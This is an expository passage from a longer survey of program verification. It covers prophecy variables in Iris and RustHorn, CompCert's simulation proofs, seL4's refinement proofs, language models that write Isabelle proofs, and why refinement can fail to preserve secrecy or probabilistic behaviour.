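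They work in *separation logic*, where an assertion can also express ownership. For example, v ↦ 5 means that the memory cell v contains 5 and that whoever holds the assertion has the exclusive right to use v. Nobody can copy this assertion, so a thread that holds it can rely on no other thread changing the cell. Their rules are part of Iris, a framework for separation logics in the proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq).

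### A coin tossed late

Their first example is a coin that a program can create and then read as often as it likes. The eager version tosses the coin on creation, while the lazy version waits until the first read. No program can tell the two apart, so both should satisfy the same specification:

- new: returns a coin c such that Coin(c, b) holds for some bit b
- read: if Coin(c, b) holds, returns b, and Coin(c, b) still holds

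For the eager coin, Coin(c, b) means that the coin's memory cell contains b. For the lazy coin, this fails because the proof of *new* would have to name b before the toss. To supply the missing bit, we add two commands to the code, *create* and *resolve*:

```
new():
    v := a new cell containing none
    p := create
    return (v, p)

read(v, p):
    if v contains a bit then return it
    r := a random bit
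    v := r
    resolve p to r
    return r
```

Each command has one rule:

- **create** returns a new name p and gives the proof the assertion Proph(p, b) for some value b.
- **resolve p to r** requires Proph(p, b) and uses it up. In return, the proof learns that b = r.

For the lazy coin, Coin(c, b) now means that either the cell contains b, or it contains none and the proof owns Proph(p, b). The second case holds after *new*. On the first read, the code tosses r and stores it, and the resolve command gives r = b. The cell then contains b, so the first case holds afterwards and later reads return b.

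If the prediction was 0 and the toss gives 1, the resolve command yields the equation 0 = 1. No real run can reach this point, so there is nothing left to prove. The rule for create does not guarantee that the prediction is a bit. If it is 17, the proof treats it as 0 until the toss, when the resolve command yields a contradiction because the toss cannot give 17.

### Resolving only once

If we could resolve p to 0 and later, in the same run, to 1, we could derive both b = 0 and b = 1, and from this contradiction prove anything about a program that runs normally. The rules prevent this through ownership. Only create produces Proph(p, b), nobody can copy it, and resolve uses it up. This also stops two threads from resolving the same prophecy in different ways.

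A coin that a program can toss repeatedly needs one prediction per toss. Proph(p, …) therefore contains a list of predicted values, and each resolve command removes the first value and lets the proof conclude that it was correct. A single prediction is the special case in which the proof uses only the first entry.

### Why the predictions come true

To justify the rules, Jung and colleagues take an arbitrary finite run of the annotated program and list, in order, the values that its resolve commands record. When the run creates a prophecy variable p, the entries for p in this list become its prediction. Each later resolve command for p then records the value at the front of the remaining entries. If the run stops before resolving p, any prediction will do.

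As with the prophecy variables of Lamport and Merz, the predictions for each run come from the run itself. Finite runs are enough because the logic proves only safety properties.

This covers the annotated program, but we want to run it without the annotations. The variable p holds only a name. The predicted value b appears in the proof's assertions but never in the program's memory, so the code cannot branch on it. The program could still misuse the name, for example by comparing two prophecy names, so the language forbids that comparison.

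The *erasure theorem* then states that if the annotated program never gets stuck and its result satisfies a property, the same is true after we replace the prophecy names with a dummy value and make the commands do nothing. This theorem serves the same purpose as Abadi and Lamport's conditions on prophecy variables. It applies only to complete programs. A statement such as {Proph(p, b)} e {Q} is not preserved by erasure, because its meaning depends on the resolve commands in e.

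### Two comparisons and one swap

The coin is a small example, and a compiler could toss it early. *Restricted double-compare single-swap*, or RDCSS, is an algorithm that Harris and colleagues published in 2002 as a building block for operations that update several memory words at once. It takes two cells, M and N, and three values, m₁, n₁ and n₂. If M contains m₁ and N contains n₁, it writes n₂ to N. It always returns the old value of N, and the whole operation must appear to happen at one instant.

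The algorithm has to do this with *compare-and-exchange*, an instruction that replaces the contents of a single cell if the cell contains an expected value. It works in two stages:

1. **Register.** The thread writes the details of its operation into a record called a *descriptor* and tries to exchange n₁ in N for a pointer to it. If N contains some other ordinary value, the operation returns that value and ends. If N points to another operation's descriptor, the thread helps to complete that operation and then tries again.
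2. **Complete.** The thread reads M. If it finds m₁, it tries to exchange the descriptor in N for n₂, and otherwise for n₁.

Several threads may try to complete the same operation. The first exchange succeeds, and the others fail because N no longer points to the descriptor.

Suppose that M contains 1 and N contains 5, and that thread T wants to change N to 6 if these are still the values:

| Step | M | N |
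|---|---|---|
| T registers its operation | 1 | descriptor |
| T reads M and finds 1 | 1 | descriptor |
| another thread writes 2 to M | 2 | descriptor |

The run can continue in at least two ways:

- T exchanges the descriptor for 6.
- A helper, H, reads M and finds 2, so it exchanges the descriptor for 5. T's own exchange then fails.

In the first continuation, the operation took effect when T read M. It cannot have taken effect at the exchange, because M was already 2 by then and N would have stayed at 5. In the second, it took effect when H read M. In general, the operation takes effect when the thread that later wins the race to update N reads M. The proof step for T's read of M therefore depends on whether T will win.

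### One prediction for all the threads

In his 2008 thesis, Vafeiadis had each thread predict whether its own exchange would succeed. A thread that predicted success made the operation take effect when it read M. But the threads predicted independently, so two might both predict success, and the operation would then take effect twice.

The proof is still wrong even though only one exchange can succeed in a real run. The contradiction appears only when the second thread attempts its exchange, and the proof must handle both reads of M before that. Vafeiadis confirmed the mistake. Zhang and colleagues had built a logic in 2012 to give his method a rigorous basis, but it allows a prediction only about a step in the same block of code, and their proof of RDCSS repeats the mistake.

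Jung and colleagues create one prophecy for the whole operation when T starts it, and store the prophecy's name in the descriptor. The prophecy predicts the order in which the threads will attempt the final exchange. The first thread in that order is the predicted winner, so there is only one.

Each thread that tries to complete the operation first gets a fresh identifier, which exists only for the proof, and then resolves the prophecy to that identifier. The resolution must happen in the same step as the exchange. Otherwise, another thread could act between the two, and the order of the resolutions could differ from the order of the exchanges. Iris therefore has a version of resolve that wraps a single machine step.

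The property they prove is *logical atomicity*, a relative of linearizability that lets proofs about larger programs treat an operation as if it were one step. In the proof, each operation starts with a token that allows and requires it to take effect exactly once. T deposits its token in a shared invariant when it registers the descriptor. The proof then follows each thread that runs the second stage:

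- If the thread is the predicted winner, it takes the token when it reads M, makes the operation take effect, and leaves a receipt in the invariant. Its exchange then succeeds, because no other thread can have removed the descriptor.
- If the thread is not the predicted winner, nothing special happens when it reads M. Its exchange should fail. If the descriptor were still there, the exchange would succeed, but resolving the prophecy would then show that this thread was first on the list, which contradicts the assumption.

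T collects the receipt after the second stage and returns. The winner may be another thread, so T's operation can take effect through a step that T did not perform.

### What Coq checked

Jung and colleagues checked the rules, the erasure theorem and all the examples in Coq. The RDCSS proof is 450 lines long, excluding comments. The development also includes proofs of logical atomicity for a snapshot algorithm and the Herlihy–Wing queue. They also added prophecies to VeriFast, a separate verifier, and used it to verify RDCSS and the larger operation built on it, as well as another snapshot algorithm and a counter split into two.

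They claim no completeness theorem like that of 1988. One known limit is that resolve can wrap around a single machine step but not an operation that has only been proved logically atomic, which makes it harder to build one data structure with such operations from another.

Others had proved RDCSS correct with *speculation*, which keeps several possible states of the specification and later discards the wrong ones, much as Jayanti and colleagues do with their set M. Jung and colleagues report that keeping all the possibilities can complicate the invariants, whereas a prophecy leaves only one future to consider at a time. A proof with prophecies has to refute predictions that turn out to be false, though. Jung and colleagues chose prophecies partly because Iris has no way to use up a token in one possible future and keep it in another.

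### Later uses and a limit

Prophecies in Iris can also serve their original purpose of proving refinement. *ReLoC Reloaded* (2020) uses them to prove that one program refines another, and the predicted value determines which step the specification program takes. *Completeness of Logical Atomicity for Linearizability in Concurrent Separation Logic* (2026) wraps a data structure's operations so that a single prophecy, created with the structure, predicts all future calls and returns of those operations.

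*Building Extensible Program Logics through Effect Handlers* (2026) derives the rules from one prediction for the whole program, which it divides among the individual prophecies.

Prophecies are unsound in logics like that of *Asynchronous Probabilistic Couplings in Higher-Order Separation Logic* (2023), which compares randomised programs by pairing a random choice in one with a random choice in the other and assuming that both have the same result.

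To see why, let one program toss two fair coins and return 1 only if both show 1, while another tosses a single fair coin and returns its result. Suppose a prophecy reveals the second toss in advance. If it will be 1, we pair the single coin with the first toss, and if it will be 0, we pair it with the second. The results agree either way, which seems to prove that the two programs return 1 equally often, but the first returns 1 a quarter of the time and the second half of the time.

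### Adding one through a borrowed reference

Rust is a programming language whose compiler checks which parts of a program may read or change each piece of memory. A variable's owner can lend it out through a *mutable reference*. Until the loan ends, the program can read or change the variable only through that reference. A proof about the owner therefore needs the variable's value at the end of the loan, which other code determines.

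Matsushita, Tsukada and Kobayashi (2020), in *RustHorn*, represent a mutable reference as a pair (a, A), where a is the value it points to now and A is the value there when the loan ends. Their main example adds one to the larger of two variables and then checks that they differ:

```
take_max(x, y):
    if *x ≥ *y then return x else return y

inc_max(a, b):
    r := take_max(&mut a, &mut b)
    *r := *r + 1
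    (the loans end)
    return a ≠ b
```

Here &mut a lends out a, and *x is the value that x points to. We treat the integers as unbounded. To show that inc_max always returns true, we need three rules:

- Lending out a variable that contains a creates the reference (a, A), where A is unknown. When the loan ends, the variable contains A.
- Writing c through the reference (a, A) turns it into (c, A).
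- Dropping the reference (a, A), which means giving it up for good, tells us that A = a.

With 5 in a and 3 in b, the references change as follows:

| Step | reference to a | reference to b | we learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| lend out both variables | (5, A) | (3, B) | |
| take_max returns the first reference and drops the second | (5, A) | | B = 3 |
| add one | (6, A) | | |
| drop the remaining reference | | | A = 6 |

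The function compares A = 6 with B = 3 and returns true. In general, if a ≥ b, then A = a + 1 and B = b, so A is larger. If a < b, then A = a and B = b + 1, so B is larger. The proof mentions no memory addresses, even though the program decides only at run time which variable to change.

Matsushita and colleagues also describe the method as guessing and checking. The translated program picks A and B at random when it lends out the variables. When it drops a reference, it compares the guess with the actual value and loops forever if they differ, so a run with a wrong guess never reaches the final comparison. They prove that, for functions without references among their inputs and outputs, the formulas describe exactly the results the program can return. The proof uses two *bisimulations*, relations in which each side can match the other's steps.

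### How well the solvers did

RustHorn translates Rust code into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. Matsushita and colleagues used matching Rust and C programs to compare it with SeaHorn, a C verifier that represents memory as one large array. For the basic version of inc_max, two solvers each proved RustHorn's formulas in less than 0.1 seconds. SeaHorn reported a false error, and handled the program correctly only after the researchers added the fact that different variables have different addresses.

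SeaHorn also raised false alarms on other programs with mutable references, mostly because of the way it approximates memory. Of the two solvers used with RustHorn, Spacer could not yet handle lists and trees properly. HoIce verified many of these programs but failed on harder ones, such as some that increase two elements of a list, and it was sometimes slow or exceeded the 180-second limit. The team wrote the programs with mutable references themselves and called the experiments preliminary. On small programs from SeaHorn's own test suite, which do not favour RustHorn in this way, both tools solved most cases.

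### Predictions that refer to each other

The list programs use the same idea, but one prediction can depend on others. If a reference to a list has the predicted value L, we can split it into a reference to the first element, with prediction X, and a reference to the rest, with prediction R. We then set L to the list that starts with X and continues with R, although X and R are still unknown. A reference to a reference creates a similar dependency, since the final value of the outer one contains the prediction of the inner one.

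Without further restrictions, such dependencies could be circular. If we set X to Y + 1 and then Y to X, we get X = X + 1, which no integer satisfies, and from this contradiction we could again prove anything. The rule against resolving a prediction twice does not prevent this, because we resolve each one only once.

If a prediction may be set only to a value that depends on no predictions except *other* ones that are still open, no circle can arise. We may then set X to Y + 1 while Y is open, but afterwards we cannot set Y to anything that mentions X, because X is no longer open. For any finite run, we can find suitable values by starting with the prediction resolved last, which depends on no other resolved prediction, and working backwards.

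References to references fit this order. When we drop the outer one, the inner one still exists, so its prediction is still open.

### Libraries with unsafe code

RustHorn's original correctness proof assumes that all code obeys the compiler's ownership rules. Many Rust libraries, including the standard growable array Vec, contain code marked *unsafe*, in which the compiler relaxes these rules. *RustHornBelt* (Matsushita, Denis and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to such libraries and proves it sound in Coq, using Iris.

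RustHornBelt could not use the prophecies of Jung and colleagues directly, because they require create and resolve commands in the program and because a resolve command has to record an actual value, so it seems impossible to set one prediction to a value that contains another. RustHornBelt therefore introduces *parametric prophecies*, which can depend on each other. A proof may use a statement about them only if it is true for every possible way of resolving the predictions.

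RustHornBelt gives each Rust type a meaning in separation logic, which describes the memory it owns, and a simpler mathematical representation, which is a pair for a mutable reference. Each kind of instruction has a formula for what must be true beforehand for a given result to hold afterwards. The three rules for references above take this form, and Coq checks that they are correct for the underlying memory operations. For a library with unsafe code, someone writes a specification in terms of the simpler representations and proves by hand, in Iris, that the code satisfies it.

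The team did this for Vec, iterators, threads, locks and several other libraries. They did not cover four libraries that count references or accesses, including Rc and RefCell, because of an unsolved technical problem in the logic.

### Verifiers for Rust

RustHornBelt provides a foundation for verification but does not verify programs automatically. To check programs that call the libraries they had specified, Matsushita and colleagues used Creusot, a semi-automated verifier built on RustHorn's representation of references, and found their specifications useful. Parts of this approach must still be taken on trust, because Creusot works on ordinary Rust code while the Coq proof covers a smaller core language, and nobody has verified Creusot's implementation.

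Creusot can also state specifications for unsafe code that it cannot verify. *A hybrid approach to semi-automated Rust verification* (2024) uses a second tool, Gillian-Rust, to verify the unsafe code and Creusot to verify the safe code. Verus, which several large verification projects have used, handles both kinds of code in one framework, with special types for writing proofs. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026) provides a semantic foundation for these types.

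### Acting on a prediction or carrying it along

The two methods make different kinds of predictions:

| | Create and resolve | Mutable references |
|---|---|---|
| what the proof predicts | any values that the resolve commands will record | the value of a variable when its loan ends |
| where predictions come from | the person writing the proof adds commands | the translation adds one for every loan |
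| when the proof resolves them | at the resolve command, if necessary in the same step as another operation | when the program drops the reference, or splits it into parts |
| what excludes a false prediction | the recorded value contradicts it | the variable's actual value contradicts it |
| what prevents a second resolution | resolve uses up the only copy of Proph | the program gives up the reference |

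In the proof of RDCSS, the prediction determines what happens next, since the operation takes effect at a read of M only if the reader is the predicted winner. In the proof of inc_max, A and B are unknown numbers in a formula, and we never need their values before the references are gone. RustHornBelt's requirement that statements hold for every way of resolving the predictions fits this second use. Treating predictions as unknowns also explains why an automatic solver can do so much of the proof. A person has to find the right prophecy for RDCSS and decide where to resolve it, whereas Rust's rules already determine both for every mutable reference.

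## A verified compiler and a verified kernel

Creusot and Verus check a program's source code, but the processor runs the compiled code, so a compiler bug can make the program violate properties proved about its source. CompCert, a compiler for a large subset of C, avoids this with a proof in Coq that compiled programs behave as their source code prescribes. In this proof, the source program is the specification and the compiled code is the implementation. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes the 2009 version, which produced PowerPC code in 14 passes and used eight intermediate languages.

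The *behaviour* of a program is the trace of its inputs and outputs, together with whether it terminates, runs for ever or *goes wrong*. A program goes wrong when it does something undefined that could make it crash, such as reading past the end of an array.

The two programs need not have exactly the same behaviours. C does not fix the order in which a program evaluates the parts of an expression, so the compiler may choose one. If the source divides by zero and never uses the result, the compiler may also remove the division, and the compiled code then does not go wrong. CompCert's theorem allows for both:

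> If the source program cannot go wrong, every behaviour of the compiled code is a behaviour of the source program.

### Two directions

CompCert relates the states of the source program to those of the compiled code, and it names its simulations after the direction of compilation:

| CompCert's name | We are given | We must find | Lynch and Vaandrager's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| forward simulation | a step of the source | matching steps of the compiled code | forward simulation from the source to the compiled code |
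| backward simulation | a step of the compiled code | matching steps of the source | forward simulation from the compiled code to the source |

Neither is a backward simulation in the sense of 1995, because both start from the states before a step.

The theorem needs a simulation that starts from the compiled code, but one that starts from the source is easier to prove. Suppose the source sets x to 2x + 1 in one step, and the compiled code doubles x and then adds 1. If x is 3, the source goes from 3 to 7 and the compiled code goes from 3 to 6 to 7. If we start from the source, we can run both instructions and compare the results. If we start from the compiled code, we also have to find a source state that corresponds to x = 6, a value that x never has in the source.

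The names "forward" and "backward" confuse people who work on such proofs. In *Forward vs. Backward Simulation in the Refinement Proof*, a thread on a forum for the seL4 kernel, one person explains why CompCert uses the easy direction, but calls that direction "backward", while Leroy calls it "forward".

### Removing instructions that do nothing

A small compiler pass that removes instructions that do nothing illustrates a proof in the easy direction. The program below has one variable, x, and each line names the line to execute next.

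| Line | Instruction | Next line in the source | Next line in the compiled code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | add 1 to x | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | do nothing | 3 | (removed) |
| 3 | do nothing | 4 | (removed) |
| 4 | print x | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | stop | | |

We link each source state to the compiled state with the same x, at the first line that the source will reach whose instruction the pass has kept. If x starts at 0, the programs run as follows:

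| Source step | Source afterwards | Compiled code afterwards | Removed instructions ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| start | line 1, x = 0 | line 1, x = 0 | 0 |
| add 1 | line 2, x = 1 | line 4, x = 1 | 2 |
| do nothing | line 3, x = 1 | line 4, x = 1 | 1 |
| do nothing | line 4, x = 1 | line 4, x = 1 | 0 |
| print 1 | line 5, x = 1 | line 5, x = 1 | 0 |

If the source executes an instruction that the pass kept, both programs are at the same line with the same x, so the compiled code executes the same instruction and the new states are linked. If the source executes a removed instruction, the compiled code stays where it is, and its state is still linked to the new source state.

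### A loop that disappears

This argument has a gap when the removed instructions form a loop. Suppose lines 1 and 2 do nothing except lead to each other, so the source runs forever without printing anything. If a faulty pass replaces the whole program with "stop", we can link every source state to the stopped program and match each source step with zero steps of the compiled code. The simulation then seems to hold, although the source runs forever and the compiled code terminates.

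Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, calls this the infinite stuttering problem. The solution is to assign each source state a *measure*, such as a natural number, that cannot decrease forever but must decrease whenever the compiled code takes no step.

In the first example, the measure is the number of removed instructions ahead. It falls from 2 to 1 to 0 while the compiled code takes no step, and it may rise again when the compiled code takes one. In the loop, the measure would have to fall forever, which a count cannot do, so the faulty pass cannot be proved correct. A correct pass keeps one of the two instructions and makes it lead back to itself.

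Most passes fit one of four patterns:

| Pattern | Steps of the compiled code for one source step | Must the measure decrease? |
|---|---|---|
| lock-step | exactly one | no |
| plus | one or more | no |
| option | one or none | if none |
| star | any number | if there may be none |

The pass above fits the option pattern. A pass that inserts instructions to move values between registers and memory may need the plus pattern. The silent steps of an endless run matter here, unlike in Abadi and Lamport's traces, because a behaviour includes whether the program terminates.

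### Turning the simulation around

CompCert's forward simulation, the easier direction to prove, shows that the compiled code can do whatever the source does, but the compiled code could do other things too. Suppose the source prints 1 and the compiled code prints either 1 or 2 at random. A forward simulation exists because the compiled code can print 1, but the compiled code is wrong because it can also print 2.

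A source program that cannot go wrong has at least one behaviour for given inputs, and by the easy direction the compiled code has that behaviour too. If the compiled code is deterministic, it has no other behaviour for those inputs, so all its behaviours are behaviours of the source.

CompCert's *Module Smallstep*, the part of the Coq development that defines the simulations, proves the same thing one step at a time. Suppose that the source is at line 2 of our first program, that the compiled code is at line 4, and that the compiled code prints x. We find the matching source steps as follows:

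- The source cannot go wrong, so it has either stopped or can take a step. It cannot have stopped, because the compiled code would then have stopped too.
- The source's next two steps match no step of the compiled code. The measure ensures that there are only finitely many such steps before one that the compiled code must match.
- That step is the print. By the easy direction, the compiled code can match it from line 4.
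- The compiled code has only one possible step from line 4, so this must be the step it took. The source therefore matches it by going from line 2 to line 5.

When several compiled steps match one source step, the proof also has to deal with the intermediate states. If the source step is silent, the source takes it immediately. In the example with 2x + 1, the source already has x = 7 when the compiled code has x = 6, and the compiled code's last step matches a stuttering step of the source. If the source step is visible, the source stutters until the compiled code performs the visible action. In both cases, the number of compiled steps left decreases, so the compiled code cannot run silently forever while the source stands still.

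The compiled code's inputs come from outside, so it only has to be deterministic once they are fixed. If the compiled code reads 7, the source step we picked may have read 4. The theorem therefore requires the source to be *receptive*, meaning that if it can receive one input at some point, it can receive any other possible input there. We can then replace the source step with one that reads 7.

CompCert can chain the forward simulations for successive passes and convert the combined simulation into a backward one just once, so only the last language has to be deterministic. Determinism is easy to prove for single-threaded assembly code. With several threads, the order in which they run can also vary, so the argument no longer applies directly.

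Forward simulation can also fail when the source program allows more than one behaviour. If the source may call either of two functions first, and each prints something, a pass that fixes the order removes one of the behaviours. The compiled code cannot match a source execution that uses the other order, so we have to prove the backward simulation directly, and CompCert has a rule for this.

### What CompCert leaves open

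The theorem guarantees nothing about a source program that can go wrong. It also allows the compiler to reject any program, so a compiler that always reports an error would satisfy it. Leroy treats this as a question of quality to settle by testing.

For some passes, CompCert runs unverified code and checks each result with a *validator*, a program that accepts only correct translations. If the validator rejects a result, compilation fails. Only the validator needs a proof, which helps when it is simpler than the pass. Passes that reorder instructions work this way.

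The 2009 proof did not cover the parser, the assembler or the linker, although later versions of the compiler have a verified parser. The proof also assumes that memory is infinite, so it does not rule out a compiled program running out of memory. Like any proof of this kind, it depends on the formal descriptions of C and of the processor.

CompCert had reached version 3.16 by September 2025. It produces code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors, according to *The CompCert verified compiler* (2026), the documentation of a modified version called Chamois CompCert.

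### A kernel in three layers

The seL4 microkernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved its C code correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL, using two refinement steps between three descriptions of the kernel. The scheduler, which decides which thread runs next, shows how they differ:

| Layer | Size | What the scheduler does |
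|---|---|---|
| abstract specification | 4,900 lines of Isabelle | picks any runnable thread, or the idle thread |
| executable specification | 13,000 lines of Isabelle | searches queues of threads, starting with the highest priority |
| C code | 8,700 lines of C | performs this search with pointers and arrays |

The team first wrote a prototype in Haskell, and a tool translated its 5,700 lines into the executable specification. They then wrote the C code by hand, because Haskell's runtime system is much bigger than the kernel and would have been hard to verify.

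Both refinement proofs use forward simulations, as Lynch and Vaandrager define them, from the implementation to the specification. According to the forum reply, this was practical because seL4's concrete code was reasonably easy to work with, whereas a compiler's assembly code usually is not.

The relation between the two specifications has to connect different data structures. The kernel controls access through *capabilities*, tokens that each authorise the use of an object such as a thread or a region of memory, and it records which capability came from which. This record is a tree in the abstract specification and a doubly linked list in the executable one, where each entry contains some information about its level in the tree. The relation links each list to the tree it represents.

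Suppose the scheduler must choose between two runnable threads, A and B, and A has the higher priority. The executable specification finds A first and picks it. The abstract specification can match this step because it may pick any runnable thread. It may also pick the idle thread, so a kernel whose scheduler always idled would satisfy this part of the abstract specification. The second refinement proof excludes such a kernel, because the C code must also follow the executable specification.

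The state machines include the programs that run on the kernel. A program's step may change any memory it can access in any way, so the proof covers faulty and malicious programs. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes and that every call to it returns, provided the proof's assumptions hold. Any property of the abstract specification that can be stated in Hoare logic also holds for the C code, but some security properties, such as secrecy, cannot be stated this way.

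### Why the kernel can reuse memory

The first refinement proof required Klein and colleagues to prove more than 150 invariants across the two specifications. Some are simple, for example that no object lies at address 0 or that the idle thread is always idle. Others connect distant parts of the kernel.

For example, before the kernel reuses a region of memory, it must make sure that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching the whole memory would take too long. Instead, the kernel looks at the capability for the region and checks only that no other capability comes from it. In simplified form, three invariants show that this is enough:

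1. If an object contains references to other objects, there is a capability for it somewhere.
2. Every capability for an object in the region comes from the capability for the region.
3. If one object refers to another, the second contains a reference that leads back to the first, directly or indirectly.

Suppose the check succeeds, so no capability is derived from the region's capability. The second invariant then implies that no capability to any object in the region exists. By the first invariant, these objects contain no references. If an object elsewhere referred to one of them, the third invariant would require a reference back, but they contain none. The kernel can therefore reuse the region, but the proof must also show that doing so preserves all three invariants.

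### Twenty person-years

Klein and colleagues report the following effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| design, Haskell prototype and C code | 2.2 |
| proof tools, libraries and formal languages | 9 |
| proof that the executable specification refines the abstract one | 8 |
| proof that the C code refines the executable specification | less than 3 |

The proof took about 20 person-years, 11 of them specific to seL4. The first refinement proof has about 110,000 lines and the second 55,000. With libraries and generated proofs, the total is 200,000 lines, more than 20 for each line of C.

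In the first refinement proof, proving invariants took 80 per cent of the effort, and proving the correspondence between the two specifications took only 20 per cent. Klein and colleagues say the second proof took less effort because the low-level executable specification already captured most of the properties of the final kernel. Their refinement framework for C also let them avoid proving any invariants about the C code.

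By the time work on the second proof started, student use of the kernel and work on an x86 version had uncovered 16 defects in the C code, and the verification found another 144. Many were typing errors or misreadings of the specification. In one case, the hardware signalled "no interrupt" with 0xFF, but one place in the code checked for a null value instead.

Changes to the kernel take more proof work when they affect existing invariants. Adapting the proof to a new call that combined several existing ones took less than a week. Adding a new kind of capability, which the kernel creates during communication and deletes after one use, changed less than 5 per cent of the code but took about a person-year to verify. Klein and colleagues estimated that the proof for a similar kernel would take six person-years with the same methods.

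### What the kernel proof assumes

The 2009 proof takes the following as correct:

- the C compiler
- the 600 lines of assembly code
- the hardware, including the management of caches
- about 1,200 lines of code that start the kernel

The kernel's proof covers only a single processor. It also cannot show that the abstract specification describes what users want. The specification is easier to inspect than the code, though, because it is a third as long when both are written in the same notation.

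*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, reports further proofs. One shows that the kernel's binary code correctly implements the C code, which removes the assumption that the compiler is correct without requiring a verified compiler. Another covers a fast path for messages between programs, and a third shows that the kernel enforces access control.

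### Proofs written by language models

Since a person had to guide most of these proofs, researchers have tried to automate the work with language models. In *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with about seven billion parameters on roughly 200,000 steps from seL4 proofs, each with an explanation of what it does. The model proved 51.67 per cent of 660 other theorems from the project. Isabelle checked every proof, so wrong proofs did not count.

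In the best earlier result, GPT-4 proved 27.06 per cent of 340 theorems. The two sets of theorems differ, so the figures do not measure the improvement exactly. The new model also proved 53.88 per cent of 451 theorems from three security projects outside seL4. Zhang and colleagues wanted a model small enough to run locally, so the result does not show what the largest models can do.

*Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives one reason why models fail, using two reasoning models' attempts to prove a theorem about seL4's invariants. Both models recognised the project but misused one of its special proof commands. The command works out what must be true before a piece of code runs so that a given statement is true afterwards.

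Zhang and colleagues gave their model each theorem with the relevant definitions and earlier lemmas, so it only had to prove statements that people had already found. In seL4's first refinement proof, however, most of the effort went into finding the right invariants and proving them.

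## A program that leaks its secret

The seL4 proof shows that any property Hoare logic can express holds for the C code if it holds for the abstract specification. Hoare logic cannot express secrecy, however, and a machine with a single secret bit shows how refinement can fail to preserve it.

The specification has a secret, which is 0 or 1 from the start and never changes, and an output, which starts blank. Its only step sets the output to 0 or 1, whatever the secret is. The implementation has the same states, but its step copies the secret to the output:

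| Secret | The specification may output | The implementation outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 or 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 1 |

The identity function is a refinement mapping because it preserves the visible part of each state, the two machines have the same initial states, and copying the secret is one of the two steps that the specification allows. The implementation is therefore correct. But someone who sees only the implementation's output learns the whole secret, whereas the specification's output reveals nothing about it.

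Jacob observed in 1989 that refinement does not preserve security. Researchers already treated this as known by 1991, when Graham-Cumming and Sanders published *On the refinement of non-interference*.

When a specification offers two options, it may mean that the implementer can choose either one, or that an observer must not be able to predict the choice. Refinement always lets the implementer choose. This allows the seL4 kernel to always pick the thread with the highest priority, although its abstract specification allows any runnable thread, and it also allows the program to leak its secret.

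### Properties of sets of traces

A *trace property* is a set of traces, and a machine satisfies it if all its traces belong to the set. Safety and liveness properties are trace properties. If every trace of the implementation is also a trace of the specification, then the implementation satisfies every trace property that the specification satisfies.

Checking secrecy means comparing traces. Let each trace contain both the secret and the output, although the observer sees only the output. Secrecy requires that for every trace with one value of the secret, there is a trace with the other value and the same output. The specification meets this requirement because it has four complete traces, one for each combination of secret and output. The implementation has only the two traces in which the output equals the secret, so neither has a matching trace with the other secret.

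Clarkson and Schneider call a requirement like this a *hyperproperty*, which is a set of sets of traces. A machine satisfies it if the set of all the machine's traces is a member. *Putting Strong Linearizability in Context* (Attiya and Enea, 2019) gives another example. "In each run, the mean response time is below a second" is a trace property, but "the mean response time over all runs is below a second" is a hyperproperty, and an implementation that drops the fast runs can violate it.

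Refinement does preserve some hyperproperties. If any two traces of the specification with the same input have the same output, the same is true of the implementation, because every pair of its traces is also a pair of the specification's. Refinement can break hyperproperties that require certain traces to exist, since an implementation may leave those traces out.

One remedy is to write a specification that allows only one output, for example 0. An implementation could still leak the secret by outputting 0 when the secret is 1 and stuttering forever when it is 0. A liveness condition that requires an output prevents this. Other remedies change the notion of refinement. Graham-Cumming and Sanders propose a way to refine a system while keeping it secure, and Mantel (2001) defines refinement operators that preserve restrictions on information flow.

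### A coin flip between two writes

An implementation can also change how likely an outcome is, even when each of its runs is correct. Golab, Higham and Woelfel (2011), in *Linearizable Implementations Do Not Suffice for Randomized Distributed Computation*, show this with a register that starts at 1 and two processes:

```
writer:  write 2;  c := 0 or 2, each with probability 1/2;  write c
reader:  read
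```

A *scheduler* decides which process takes the next step. Suppose it wants the reader to get as small a value as possible on average. If the register is *atomic*, meaning that each operation happens in one step, the scheduler has three options:

| The read happens | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|
| before both writes | 1 | 1 |
| between the writes | 2 | 2 |
| after both writes | 0 or 2 | 1 |

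Waiting for the coin does not help, because once the coin has landed, the register holds 2 until the second write. The reader gets 2 if c is 2 and at best 0 if c is 0, so the lowest possible average is 1.

Now we replace the atomic register with a linearizable one by Vidyasankar, which uses one cell for each possible value. Each cell contains a single bit, and the register's value is the lowest position that contains a 1. The operations work as follows:

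- To write v, a process puts 1 into cell v and then 0 into each lower cell, from v − 1 down to 0.
- To read, a process goes up from cell 0 until it finds a 1. It then goes back down to cell 0 and returns the lowest position where it found a 1.

The scheduler lets the reader go up, then lets the writer do all its work, and finally lets the reader go down:

| Step | Cell 0 | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
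| the reader goes up and stops at cell 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| the writer writes 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| if c = 0, the writer writes 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| if c = 2, the writer writes 2 again | 0 | 0 | 1 |

On its way down from cell 1, the reader checks only cell 0. If c is 0, it reads a 1 there and returns 0. If c is 2, it reads a 0 and returns 1. Each case has probability 1/2, so the average return value is 1/2. The scheduler uses the same order of steps in both cases, so its choices do not depend on the coin.

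Both runs are linearizable. The read takes effect after both writes when the reader returns 0, and before both when it returns 1. But the writer flips the coin after the first write has returned. With an atomic register, the read has by then either happened before that write or not, and the flip cannot change this.

Golab and colleagues find the same effect in the snapshot algorithm of Afek and colleagues. In the full version, each writer first takes a snapshot and stores it next to its new value. A reader that sees the same writer write twice may return the stored snapshot instead of trying again. In the example, three registers start at 0. One process writes 2 and then 0 to its register, another writes 6, flips a coin and writes 8 or −8, and the third takes a snapshot. The scheduler's goal is to make the sum of the snapshot low.

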